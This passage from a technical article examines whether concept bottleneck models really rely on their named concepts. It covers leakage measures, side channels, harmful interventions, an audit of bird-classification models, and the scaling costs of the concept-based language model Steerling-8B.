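A very large vocabulary can also shrink the gap, by letting the final layer recover the backbone's output with little regard to what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that a linear final layer can largely do this once there are about half as many concepts as numbers in that output. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts for a backbone that outputs 2,048 numbers. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that another method, LaBo, used up to 10,000 concepts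 on ImageNet, which makes its decisions hard to explain.

### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

Tapli and colleagues show how a model can bypass its concepts. Many recent models compute concept scores as W_c h, where h is the backbone's output and W_c is a table of weights. They then multiply the concept scores by a second table, W_F, to get class scores. The two tables can be combined into a single table, W = W_F W_c, so the class scores are W h. With enough concepts, W can equal the table an ordinary linear classifier would learn, regardless of what the concepts are called.

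To test this, Tapli and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with random strings of letters, and separately with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The linear models still scored over 85% on the 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers then added a non-linear step to the part that computes the concept scores, so that the two tables could no longer be combined into one. After that, an irrelevant vocabulary lowered accuracy by about 25 points. But even with relevant concepts, the non-linear model was less accurate before distillation, at 82.3% against 88.0% for the linear one, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the linear model, which can ignore its concepts.

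The non-linear results also need some caution, because it is uncertain how much the concepts contributed in the most accurate models. Tapli and colleagues ran the irrelevant-vocabulary test with concept scores from SAIL, a vision-language model that clearly separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. But their smallest accuracy gaps came mostly from another model, SigLIP, which separates them far less clearly.

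A model can also answer correctly using badly learned concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that take their concept labels from vision-language models. It gave each method the experts' vocabulary and compared the learned concepts with human annotations on three datasets. The labels sometimes differed noticeably from the experts', and a model's accuracy on the task was a poor guide to the quality of its concepts. The paper illustrates the problem with a model that detects neckties wrongly but still uses "necktie" to tell male celebrities from female ones.

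The way researchers label concepts can also give away the answer. De Santis and colleagues examined a method that labels a concept only in images of the species assigned to it. A concept that appears with only one species nearly identifies that species. On the bird images, the method came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy with random words as concepts, using one or two of them per prediction. When they labelled every concept across all the images, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts. Zhao and colleagues also restrict each concept's labels to its assigned classes, which may explain part of their negative gaps, though some of their concepts cover several classes.

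## How much of that accuracy comes through the named concepts?

A developer can avoid meaningless vocabularies and labels that give away the species. But even with sensible concepts that it predicts correctly, a concept bottleneck model can still bypass its vocabulary, because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no.

### How a correct score can carry an extra bit

In the majority example, a vocabulary that names only the first two of the three bits limits accuracy to 75%. Suppose that when the first bit is 1, the model scores it 0.95 if the unnamed third bit is 1 and 0.75 if the third bit is 0. When the first bit is 0, it gives scores of 0.25 and 0.05 in the same way. The final stage can distinguish the four scores, so it can recover the third bit as well as the first. Accuracy then rises to 100%, while both named concepts are still correct after rounding.

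Joint training rewards this. If the model can read the first bit perfectly, scores of exactly 0 and 1 would bring its concept loss to zero, while the leaky scores would raise it to 0.17 on average. But the leaky scores also lower the task loss by 0.35, which is the missing half bit in the units of the loss. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 on the bird photographs, so the higher concept loss would add less than 0.002 to the total there. A heavier weight might not prevent the leak, because scores of 0.999 and 0.99 would carry the same bit while adding much less to the concept loss, as long as the final stage learned to magnify the difference.

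Something close to this happens in practice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested models on predicting whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive. The models saw seven quantities computed from those numbers, and the only named concepts were the signs of two of the hidden numbers. A network given the true values of the two concepts was right 75% of the time, while a jointly trained bottleneck model with the same concepts was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers also tried adding an unlabelled neuron for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably learn to represent that concept, and the named scores still leaked extra information.

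### Soft and hard concepts

Scores like 0.95 and 0.75 are soft concepts, which a model passes on as numbers such as probabilities. If the model uses hard concepts instead, it passes on only yes or no, so both scores become a yes and the leak in the majority example disappears.

Two groups of researchers drew attention to leakage in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays through a single concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Adding the other nine concepts therefore improved accuracy only slightly, which makes little sense if the predicted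 grade depends on what the concepts mean.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed leakage on joint training, because models whose concept stage was trained without the grades did only about as well as the true concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept stage to score each image for "is a four" and "is a five", so the right answer was always no. A second stage, trained afterwards on those two scores, still distinguished odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The scores varied slightly with the shapes of the digits.

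Hard concepts leak less, but they can still carry more information than a developer intends. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images. With 100 of these concepts, models classified digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy from hard values and 92% from soft ones. The true values of the random concepts are informative too, so this isn't quite leakage. But it makes good accuracy through hard concepts weak evidence that the concepts are relevant, at least when there are many of them.

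### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Concept–task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with the concept's true value:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y).

Here Cᵢ is the true value of one concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and I(A;B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Leakage between concepts is how much more information two scores carry about each other than the two true values do. Parisini and colleagues average the first measure over concepts and the second over pairs of concepts. They estimate the information from each example's nearest neighbours because soft scores can take any value. If examples with similar scores tend to have the same answer, the score carries information about the answer.

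In the majority example, the true first bit provides 0.19 bits of information about the answer and the leaky score provides 0.5, so the score's concept–task leakage is 0.31 bits. The leakage would be the same if the score for the first bit had revealed the second bit instead of the third, even though the second bit is already in the vocabulary and the final stage would receive no new information.

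The measure in Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, separates these cases:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This is the information that the scores add about the answer once the true value of every concept is known. It is half a bit when the third bit leaks and zero when the second one does. The information lost to an incomplete vocabulary, I(X;Y|C), is the same quantity with the photograph in place of the scores. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the share of the lost information that leakage recovers, which is all of it in the majority example.

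Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts plus the scores. The estimated leakage is the difference between their average losses. The researchers tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled how much leaked. The estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but they depended on the type of classifier. Random forests often produced negative estimates, even though leakage cannot be negative.

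A model can also have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the two measures from Parisini and colleagues to four types of model. The energy-based model scored almost zero on both because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so no information leaked through its concepts.

### Auditing the bird models

The most detailed check on a real dataset is the audit that Saralajew and colleagues published in October 2026. They first compared the species-level labels that most bird models train on with the crowd workers' original labels for each photograph. The two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the judgments that workers were most certain of raises agreement to 84%. In most of the conflicts, the worker saw a feature that the species label marks as absent, as can happen when males and females look different.

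A model that reported only what is visible in each photograph should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but the two standard models in the audit matched them about 95%of the time. To reach 95%, a model has to identify the species, at least roughly, and then fill in the features that species usually has. High concept accuracy on this dataset is partly a sign that the model is inferring the concepts from the species instead of using them to identify it.

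Saralajew and colleagues then gave several kinds of classifier the workers' concept labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly above 70%.

The 37.5% figure is a reference level, not an upper limit. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and some workers recorded features of body parts that weren't visible. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail that a network could legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. Better labels would probably support higher accuracy, though nobody knows how much higher.

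#### Recovering the species from the scores

If a model makes its predictions through its visible concept scores, a simple classifier trained on those scores should match its accuracy. It doesn't for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector. With species-level labels, these models were 76.9% accurate, but a classifier using only their visible scores reached 69.7%. A classifier using the internal vectors reached 75.0%, so most of the missing information was in the vectors, where a person reading the scores would not see it. With per-photograph labels, the difference was larger, at 67.5% against 52.2%.

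The figures for the ordinary bottleneck model with species-level labels were 72.6% and 69.0%. Part of that 3.6-point difference may come from how the researchers trained the second classifier. Even if all of it were leakage, it would be a small part of the 35.1-point gap between 72.6% and 37.5%. Most of the unexplained accuracy is in the scores themselves.

With species-level labels, turning the scores into hard concepts lowered the accuracy recoverable from the ordinary model's scores by only 0.6 points, from 69.0% to 68.5%. A correct set of yes-or-no species-level labels is enough to identify the species, so the decimals in the scores don't need to carry extra information. With per-photograph labels, recoverable accuracy fell more. It went from 57.2% to 52.1% for the ordinary model, while for the concept embedding model it went from 52.2% to 38.8%, which is close to the reference level.

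#### Shrinking the view

To find where the information enters, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each concept from a single patch of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and varied the patch size. They trained it only on concepts, using species-level labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to the scores.

| What each concept score can draw on | Concepts correct | Species accuracy from the scores |
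|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the concept scores gave roughly the same species accuracy as the workers' labels. This suggests that most of the other 29 points came from using the rest of the bird, or the background, to score a concept that belongs to one part. But small patches also make concepts harder to recognize, because a feature such as a wing pattern may not fit inside one, and concept accuracy fell along with species accuracy. The network also had to change with the patch size, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with leakage.

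There is also an error in the other direction. The 33-pixel model still matched 90.4% of the species-level labels, well above the 82% expected from a model that predicts only what is visible, because it often used the head to recognise the species. Its highest-scoring patches were close to the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but close to the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. Training on per-photograph labels changed these figures to 59% and 46%.

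Joint training increased the leakage again. When Saralajew and colleagues added the species loss to the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

#### Blurring the evidence

The last test works on any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. If "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower its score more than blurring a random area does.

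For the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.44, which was 0.36 more than a random blur did. For the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, it lowered the score by 0.034, only 0.017 more than a random blur did. The two scales aren't comparable, but each model can be tested against its own random blur, and the concept embedding model barely passes that test. Blurring the part still changed that model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of it.

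### The constraint that was never there

Almudévar and colleagues argue that none of this should be surprising. Training a bottleneck model requires each score to predict its concept, but allows the score to contain other information too. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the training objective, as long as the concept could be recovered from it. The narrow layer limits only how many numbers pass through, and a single number with enough decimal places can hold a great deal of information.

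The remedy is a third term in the loss, which penalises the squared distance between each score and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. In the majority example, this would pull the score for the first bit to the same value regardless of the third bit. The method also adds random noise to every score, which masks small differences that the final stage might otherwise magnify. A weight sets how strict the constraint is.

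To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left relevant properties off the concept lists. For the birds, they kept 12 of the 27 groups of attributes. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the omitted properties, as a share of the largest possible reduction. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the strictest version of their own model. The first two datasets show simple scenes, and the task is to name an object's shape.

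| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple scenes) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On the photographs, the constraint lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, but it left much of the measured leakage in place, including nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. On the simple scenes, it removed all the leakage, and accuracy fell by 70 points or more. The ordinary model had been almost perfect on those scenes, even though the concepts carry very little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a failure, since the lost points never came from the concepts.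 Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with removing all leakage, because a model with an incomplete set of concepts needs some of it for good accuracy. However, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its predictions worse.

### What a strict bottleneck would cost

Koh and colleagues' joint model trailed the standard network by 2.4 points on the birds, but that gap is much too low an estimate of the accuracy lost by identifying birds strictly through the named concepts. Their independently trained model, which trailed by 6.5 points, gives a better estimate, because its final stage wasn't trained on the concept scores and so couldn't learn to use extra information hidden in them. Even 6.5 points is probably too low, because the concept stage could still fill in features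 that the photograph doesn't show.

Judging by the audit, the gap would be tens of points if the concepts had to describe what is visible in each photograph. The 33-pixel model was 29 points behind the version that had access to the whole bird. A model at the 37.5% reference level would be 45 points behind the standard network's 82.5%. Both figures are rough, because noisy labels and small patches exaggerate the gap, while the 33-pixel model's use of the head hides some of it. Carefully relabelling the same photographs could narrow the gap considerably.

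Saralajew and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other datasets, and the knee x-ray results support that warning, since even the independently trained model was no less accurate there than the standard network. Margeloiu and colleagues found that giving this model the true values of all ten concepts would reduce its typical error from 0.44 to 0.16, so the concepts contain far more useful information than the models extract from the image. The one-concept experiment showed that the joint model can leak on the x-rays, but it gains very little from leaking when it has all ten concepts.

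## Should a model be allowed to use information outside its concepts?

On the bird photographs, restricting a model to what its concepts mean would probably lower its accuracy by tens of points. Researchers disagree about whether to accept that loss. Almudévar and colleagues want each score to contain information about its own concept only. Espinosa Zarlenga would let the model use other information, as long as it doesn't interfere with the concepts.

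Both sides have reason to dislike extra information hidden in the concept scores, because it can spoil interventions. In the majority example, the leaky model's score for the first bit (0.95 or 0.75 for yes, 0.25 or 0.05 for no) also encoded the unnamed third bit, so its answers were always right. If a person confirms the first bit, the usual method replaces the score with a fixed value near the top or bottom of its range, here 0.95 for yes and 0.05 for no. But in the final stage, 0.95 also signals that the third bit is 1, and 0.05 that it is 0, so the model's answer always matches the first bit. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the concept was already correct.

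### A separate path for everything else

A side channel keeps the extra information separate from the concept scores. The model computes additional numbers with no assigned meaning, and the final stage uses them along with the scores. If one of these numbers encodes the third bit, the concept scores don't have to, and a person can correct the first bit without changing the third. The vectors in concept embedding models also work as side channels. In another design, the side channel determines which of several logic rules to apply to the concepts.

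However, the final stage doesn't have to use the concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear final step in which a single unlabelled number already contains the answer, so the formula is easy to read but doesn't explain the answer.

To measure this dependence, they run each model in two modes. Default mode is normal use. In bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel with a value that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can change the prediction. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree:

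SIS = average over inputs of 1[default prediction = bottleneck prediction],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they don't. In the majority example, fixing the third bit at 0 leaves the answer unchanged for three quarters of inputs, so the score is 0.75. If the side channel carried the whole answer and the final stage ignored the concepts, the score would still be 0.5, because a constant guess agrees with a balanced yes-or-no answer half the time. With 200 bird species, it would be close to zero. A score of 0.6 therefore means very different things on different tasks.

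Debot and Marra also add a training penalty for any difference between the two modes, with a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for independence. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on independence, even when adding handwritten digits with a flexible final step, where the concepts were all they needed. With the penalty, the models with a flexible final step hardly used the side channel and stayed accurate, so those trained without it had gained almost nothing by relying on the side channel.

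On the celebrity photographs, where the listed attributes don't fully determine the answer, a higher score does reduce accuracy, though the first increase reduces it only slightly. Among models with a linear final step, the most accurate one trained with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, compared with 84.94% without it. The penalty also changed how the model judged whether someone was young, shifting weight from unlabelled numbers to attributes such as gray hair. But Debot and Marra chose the most accurate penalised model for this comparison, so the 0.19-point difference doesn't measure how much giving up the side channel altogether would reduce accuracy.

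The score also doesn't measure information that leaks through the concepts themselves. An ordinary bottleneck model would score a perfect 1 however much it leaked, because it has no side channel. Debot and Marra guard against this leakage by using hard concepts and preventing the task loss from shaping them. Even so, a model could still infer a hidden wing colour from the species, as the audit of the bird models found.

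### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that since real concept lists are usually incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere else. On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Both rely on the assumption that the model's representation of each concept splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it doesn't. R stands for all the remainders together.

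Sufficiency requires the remainders to supply whatever the concepts lack:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Localisation requires each concept's own contribution to sit in the part that a correction changes:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. If the remainder held a copy of "curved beak", for instance, the left side would shrink towards zero, because the score for the beak would add nothing new.

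In the majority example, a side channel that carries exactly the third bit is sufficient, since it supplies the missing half bit of information. But it fails the formula for localisation. Given only the second bit, the first provides 0.31 bits of information about the majority. Given the third bit as well, the first provides 0.5, because the bits are more informative together. The formula therefore excludes a side channel that seems ideal and fits the idea behind localisation.

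To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of species loss(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

C := c means replacing every predicted concept with its true value before the final stage runs. This term then penalises any mistake the model makes despite having the right concepts, which encourages it to put the missing information in the side channel. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation is too hard to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using a concept where it is already encoded is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

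The main test compares two models on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. One has a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers and trains with the extra term. The other is a strict, independently trained bottleneck.

| Measure | With side channel | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. The side channel raised species accuracy by almost 26 points, and the model predicted the concepts about as well as it did without the channel.

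The side-channel model and the strict model also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final stage. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss term, the overlap between the side-channel model and the strict one dropped to 2.01. Correcting concepts raised the side-channel model's accuracy too. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the side-channel model shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict one does.

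### Do these measures show that a person can understand the decision?

Given the gap between their accuracies, the two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs. On those photographs, someone who used only the concept scores and the strict model's rule to predict the side-channel model's output would be wrong. This can happen even when the two models have similar lists of large weights, because five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and a small weight matters a great deal if it multiplies a large number.

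The response to corrections is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) tested models with correct concepts and then with concepts taken from another image chosen at random. If a model depends on its concepts, random ones should ruin its predictions. One task used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the concepts were 20 broader groups of five classes each. The table gives accuracy in each condition.

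| Task | Model | Predicted concepts | Correct concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Strict | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Side channel kept independent of concepts | 60% | 83% | 8% |
| Birds (CUB) | Strict | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| Birds (CUB) | Plain side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Birds (CUB) | Side channel kept independent of concepts | 76% | 96% | 19% |

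With a plain side channel, supplying correct concepts raised accuracy on the birds by 14 points, which would usually count as a good response to interventions. But supplying random concepts lowered it by only 4 points, so the model could use the concepts but could also identify most birds without them. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the final stage on true concepts together with the side channel, which is much the same as minimising L_int. Minimising L_int alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model depends on its concepts.

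The independent side channels did much better. Training penalised mutual information between the side channel and the concepts, which lowered performance by 3 points on the birds and not at all on CIFAR-100. This is the best evidence that a developer can allow extra information and still make the concepts matter. But the concepts still don't give a complete account, because, as Debot and Marra point out, a side channel that repeats nothing in the concepts can contribute a great deal that nobody can read.

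Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that concept quality, weights and responses to corrections are only proxies for interpretability, and uses them because the critics do. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that without an agreed definition of interpretability, nobody can test the claim that leakage reduces it. But the Sidechannel Independence Score provides one testable definition, and models trained only for accuracy do badly on it.

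### When a correct correction does harm

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in October 2026 that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections are safe. However small the chance that the model misreads a concept, they construct a case in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds, but correcting the concept increases the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The increase can be unlimited only because squared error has no upper bound.

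The final stage learns to combine the side channel with the concepts as the model predicts them, including its mistakes. Suppose a model often mislabels the beaks of young gulls as curved, and its final stage has learned to classify a bird as a gull when "curved beak" appears with a certain pattern in the side channel. When a birdwatcher corrects the beak, the side channel stays the same, and the final stage receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. This can also happen without a side channel if someone corrects one concept but not the others that usually go with it.

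L_int trains the model for the case where a person has corrected every concept, but few people would check 50 concepts for one bird. So Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 no longer did harm on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

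Adding a second term, L_mono, reduced this to 51.4% by penalising any rise in loss when one more concept is corrected. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. These percentages overstate the problem because they count even tiny rises. The largest rise in a sequence averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms. The harm also grew as the concept lists became less complete, which is where Espinosa Zarlenga's case for leakage is strongest.

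### When the photographs change

Side channels can do more damage when the data in use differ from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random specks to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. In a strict model, each correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so correcting every concept removes all information from the noisy photograph. The strict model was then as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects one of two vectors, both of which the model computes from the noisy photograph. Even with every concept corrected, this model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

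They call this leakage poisoning, and it matters because an expert's help would be most useful on unusual images. A radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in a poor scan. The researchers sensibly propose that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. Most of the models with side channels did worse than that on noisy images.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a vector that is the same for all photographs, plus an adjustment computed from each photograph. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99 the adjustment keeps 92% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. The model thus relies less on this side channel when it is unsure of the concepts, as it tends to be on unfamiliar images.

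With a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate on clean photographs, compared with 56.5% for a strict model and 71.4% for an unconstrained one. The gate helped more with corrections than with noise. When specks covered 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy without corrections fell to 29.7%, only slightly better than the concept embedding model's 24.1%. On animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48 points after corrections. MixCEM may still fail if the image is so poor that the expert can't recognise the concept either, and the gate would stay open if the model were confident but wrong.

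### A complete account or a partial one

Almudévar and colleagues would advise a birdwatcher to trust a model in which each concept's score reflects only that concept. If the model names the wrong species, the cause is a misread concept, a faulty rule or a gap in the list of concepts, and the birdwatcher can check for each. Espinosa Zarlenga would advise trusting the more accurate model and treating its concepts as some of the reasons for its answer, noting that experts also sometimes give only partial explanations.

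Espinosa Zarlenga holds that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong, because if nothing leaks, the concepts account for every prediction. But the predictions are often wrong. With 22 concepts, the strict bird model misidentified the species more than half the time, and few people would want to use it, however clear its reasons.

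The side-channel model is the better choice for someone who only needs the species, but someone who has to justify a decision or catch its errors has more reason to prefer the strict model, particularly if the images may change. Debot and Marra's two modes could serve both users. A developer could run both modes on every photograph and show the user whether the concepts alone lead to the same answer. If they don't, the user would know that the stated reasons are not enough to reach it.

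## What does it cost to build a language model on labelled concepts?

The bird models choose among 200 species. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, in text on any subject, so a list of 112 concepts would leave out almost everything it needs. The company Guide Labs tried to address this with Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, which has over 33,000 labelled concepts and two side channels for whatever they miss. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

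Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, conclude that its concepts reduce capability only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but they publish enough detail for others to check much of it.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B has an ordinary network of 32 layers, which produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every position in the text. A standard language model would turn h directly into a score for each token that could go there. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

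h = k + u + ε.

Every concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers and an activation between 0 and 1. The first part of h, k, is the sum of the vectors of 33,732 labelled concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns on its own during training. The residual, ε, is the rest of h.

The step from h to the scores is linear, so the score of any token y splits in the same way:

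score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

W_y is a list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If "finch" scores 10, labelled concepts such as "birdwatching" might supply 2, unlabelled concepts 5 and the residual 3. The 2 would be the sum of each labelled concept's contribution. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each score.

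The sum is exact because ε is defined as the difference between h and k + u, so it would be exact even if every concept had the wrong name. The three parts also add up to the original h in normal use, so the concepts don't limit what reaches the output, and only training can push the model to use them.

Training therefore adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. One of them teaches the labelled concepts. Its labels apply to whole passages, so the model gives the concept a probability at each token (p₁, p₂ and so on) and combines them into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

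1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If "birdwatching" has a probability of 0.5 at one token, 0.2 at another and 0 elsewhere, its probability for the passage is 0.6. A second loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reconstruct what the labelled ones leave out, and a third penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly removes parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

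To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replace the predicted labelled concepts with the correct ones during training. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), keeping half of these replacements instead of phasing them out completely made the concepts more meaningful with no measurable loss of capability. A language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens matched its name, and the average was 3.7 out of 5 when they kept half the replacements and about 2.6 when they phased them all out.

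Producing the labels automatically also took fairly little computing power. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and software grouped the tags into concepts. A much smaller model then labelled the training text. Judging by that model's size, this labelling took roughly 2% as much computing power as training Steerling-8B. In a pilot study, people rated how well concept names fitted the words typical of each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other people averaged 3.50.

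### Is the cost in the loss or in the exponent?

To measure how much capability a language model loses when it is built on concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each with and without concepts, which gave four families of models. One kind writes from left to right. The other kind, diffusion models such as Steerling-8B, starts with blanked-out tokens and fills them in, not necessarily in order.

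For each family, they set four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget. The models ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concepts. They estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget, then fitted the formula

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training.

If concepts raise a by 2% and b stays at 0.060, a model with concepts needs about 39% more computing power than an ordinary model to reach the same loss, at every scale. If concepts lower b instead, the percentage grows with scale. For example, suppose the two models start level but concepts lower b to 0.058. The model with concepts then needs 27% more computing power once the ordinary model's budget has grown a thousandfold, and 61% more once it has grown a millionfold.

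The table gives the fitted exponents. The last column, from a separate fit, estimates the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became.

| Kind of model | Concepts | Exponent b | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in computing power | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | No | 0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 |
| Left to right | Yes | 0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 |
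| Diffusion | No | 0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion | Yes | 0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues call the cost a "small, fixed" offset. They describe it in one place as a shift in the exponents and in another as a shift in the loss. The fits show a shift in the exponents that favours the models with concepts, so those models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones if the curves continued.

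Madsen and colleagues don't expect that to happen. They point out that the concept list takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, which makes small models with concepts unusually inefficient. As a result, the curve starts too high and looks too steep. This bias also makes it impossible to tell what the exponent would be in large models, where the list takes up little space. It could be slightly worse than the ordinary model's. The ordinary left-to-right model's exponent is 0.060 ± 0.002 (90% confidence interval), so a difference as small as the one in the example would be hard to detect even without the bias.

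The estimated floors are another reason to distrust the fits. Concepts seem to lower the floor by about 0.7 in both kinds of model. There is no obvious reason why models with concepts should do so much better with unlimited resources, since they have the same kind of network and predict the same text as the models without them.

The experiment also covers a narrower range of computing power than Madsen and colleagues describe. They refer to three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget is only about 50 times the smallest. The ordinary families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the families with concepts from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so they overlap only in the tenfold range from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰.

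Steerling-8B extends the range, with a training budget about 250 times the largest used for the small models, but there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with. Its loss was 2.72, whereas the better of two extrapolations from the small models predicted 2.61. The prediction was reasonably good for such a long extrapolation, but the model did worse than predicted.

The best-supported conclusion is that this concept module slightly reduces performance in small models. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, reach a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the design. They compared models with and without concepts at three sizes, using the same network and data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same throughout training. The loss curves were also nearly parallel, which would mean that concepts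 raise loss by a fixed amount. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo all work at Guide Labs, and there seems to be no independent replication of either experiment.

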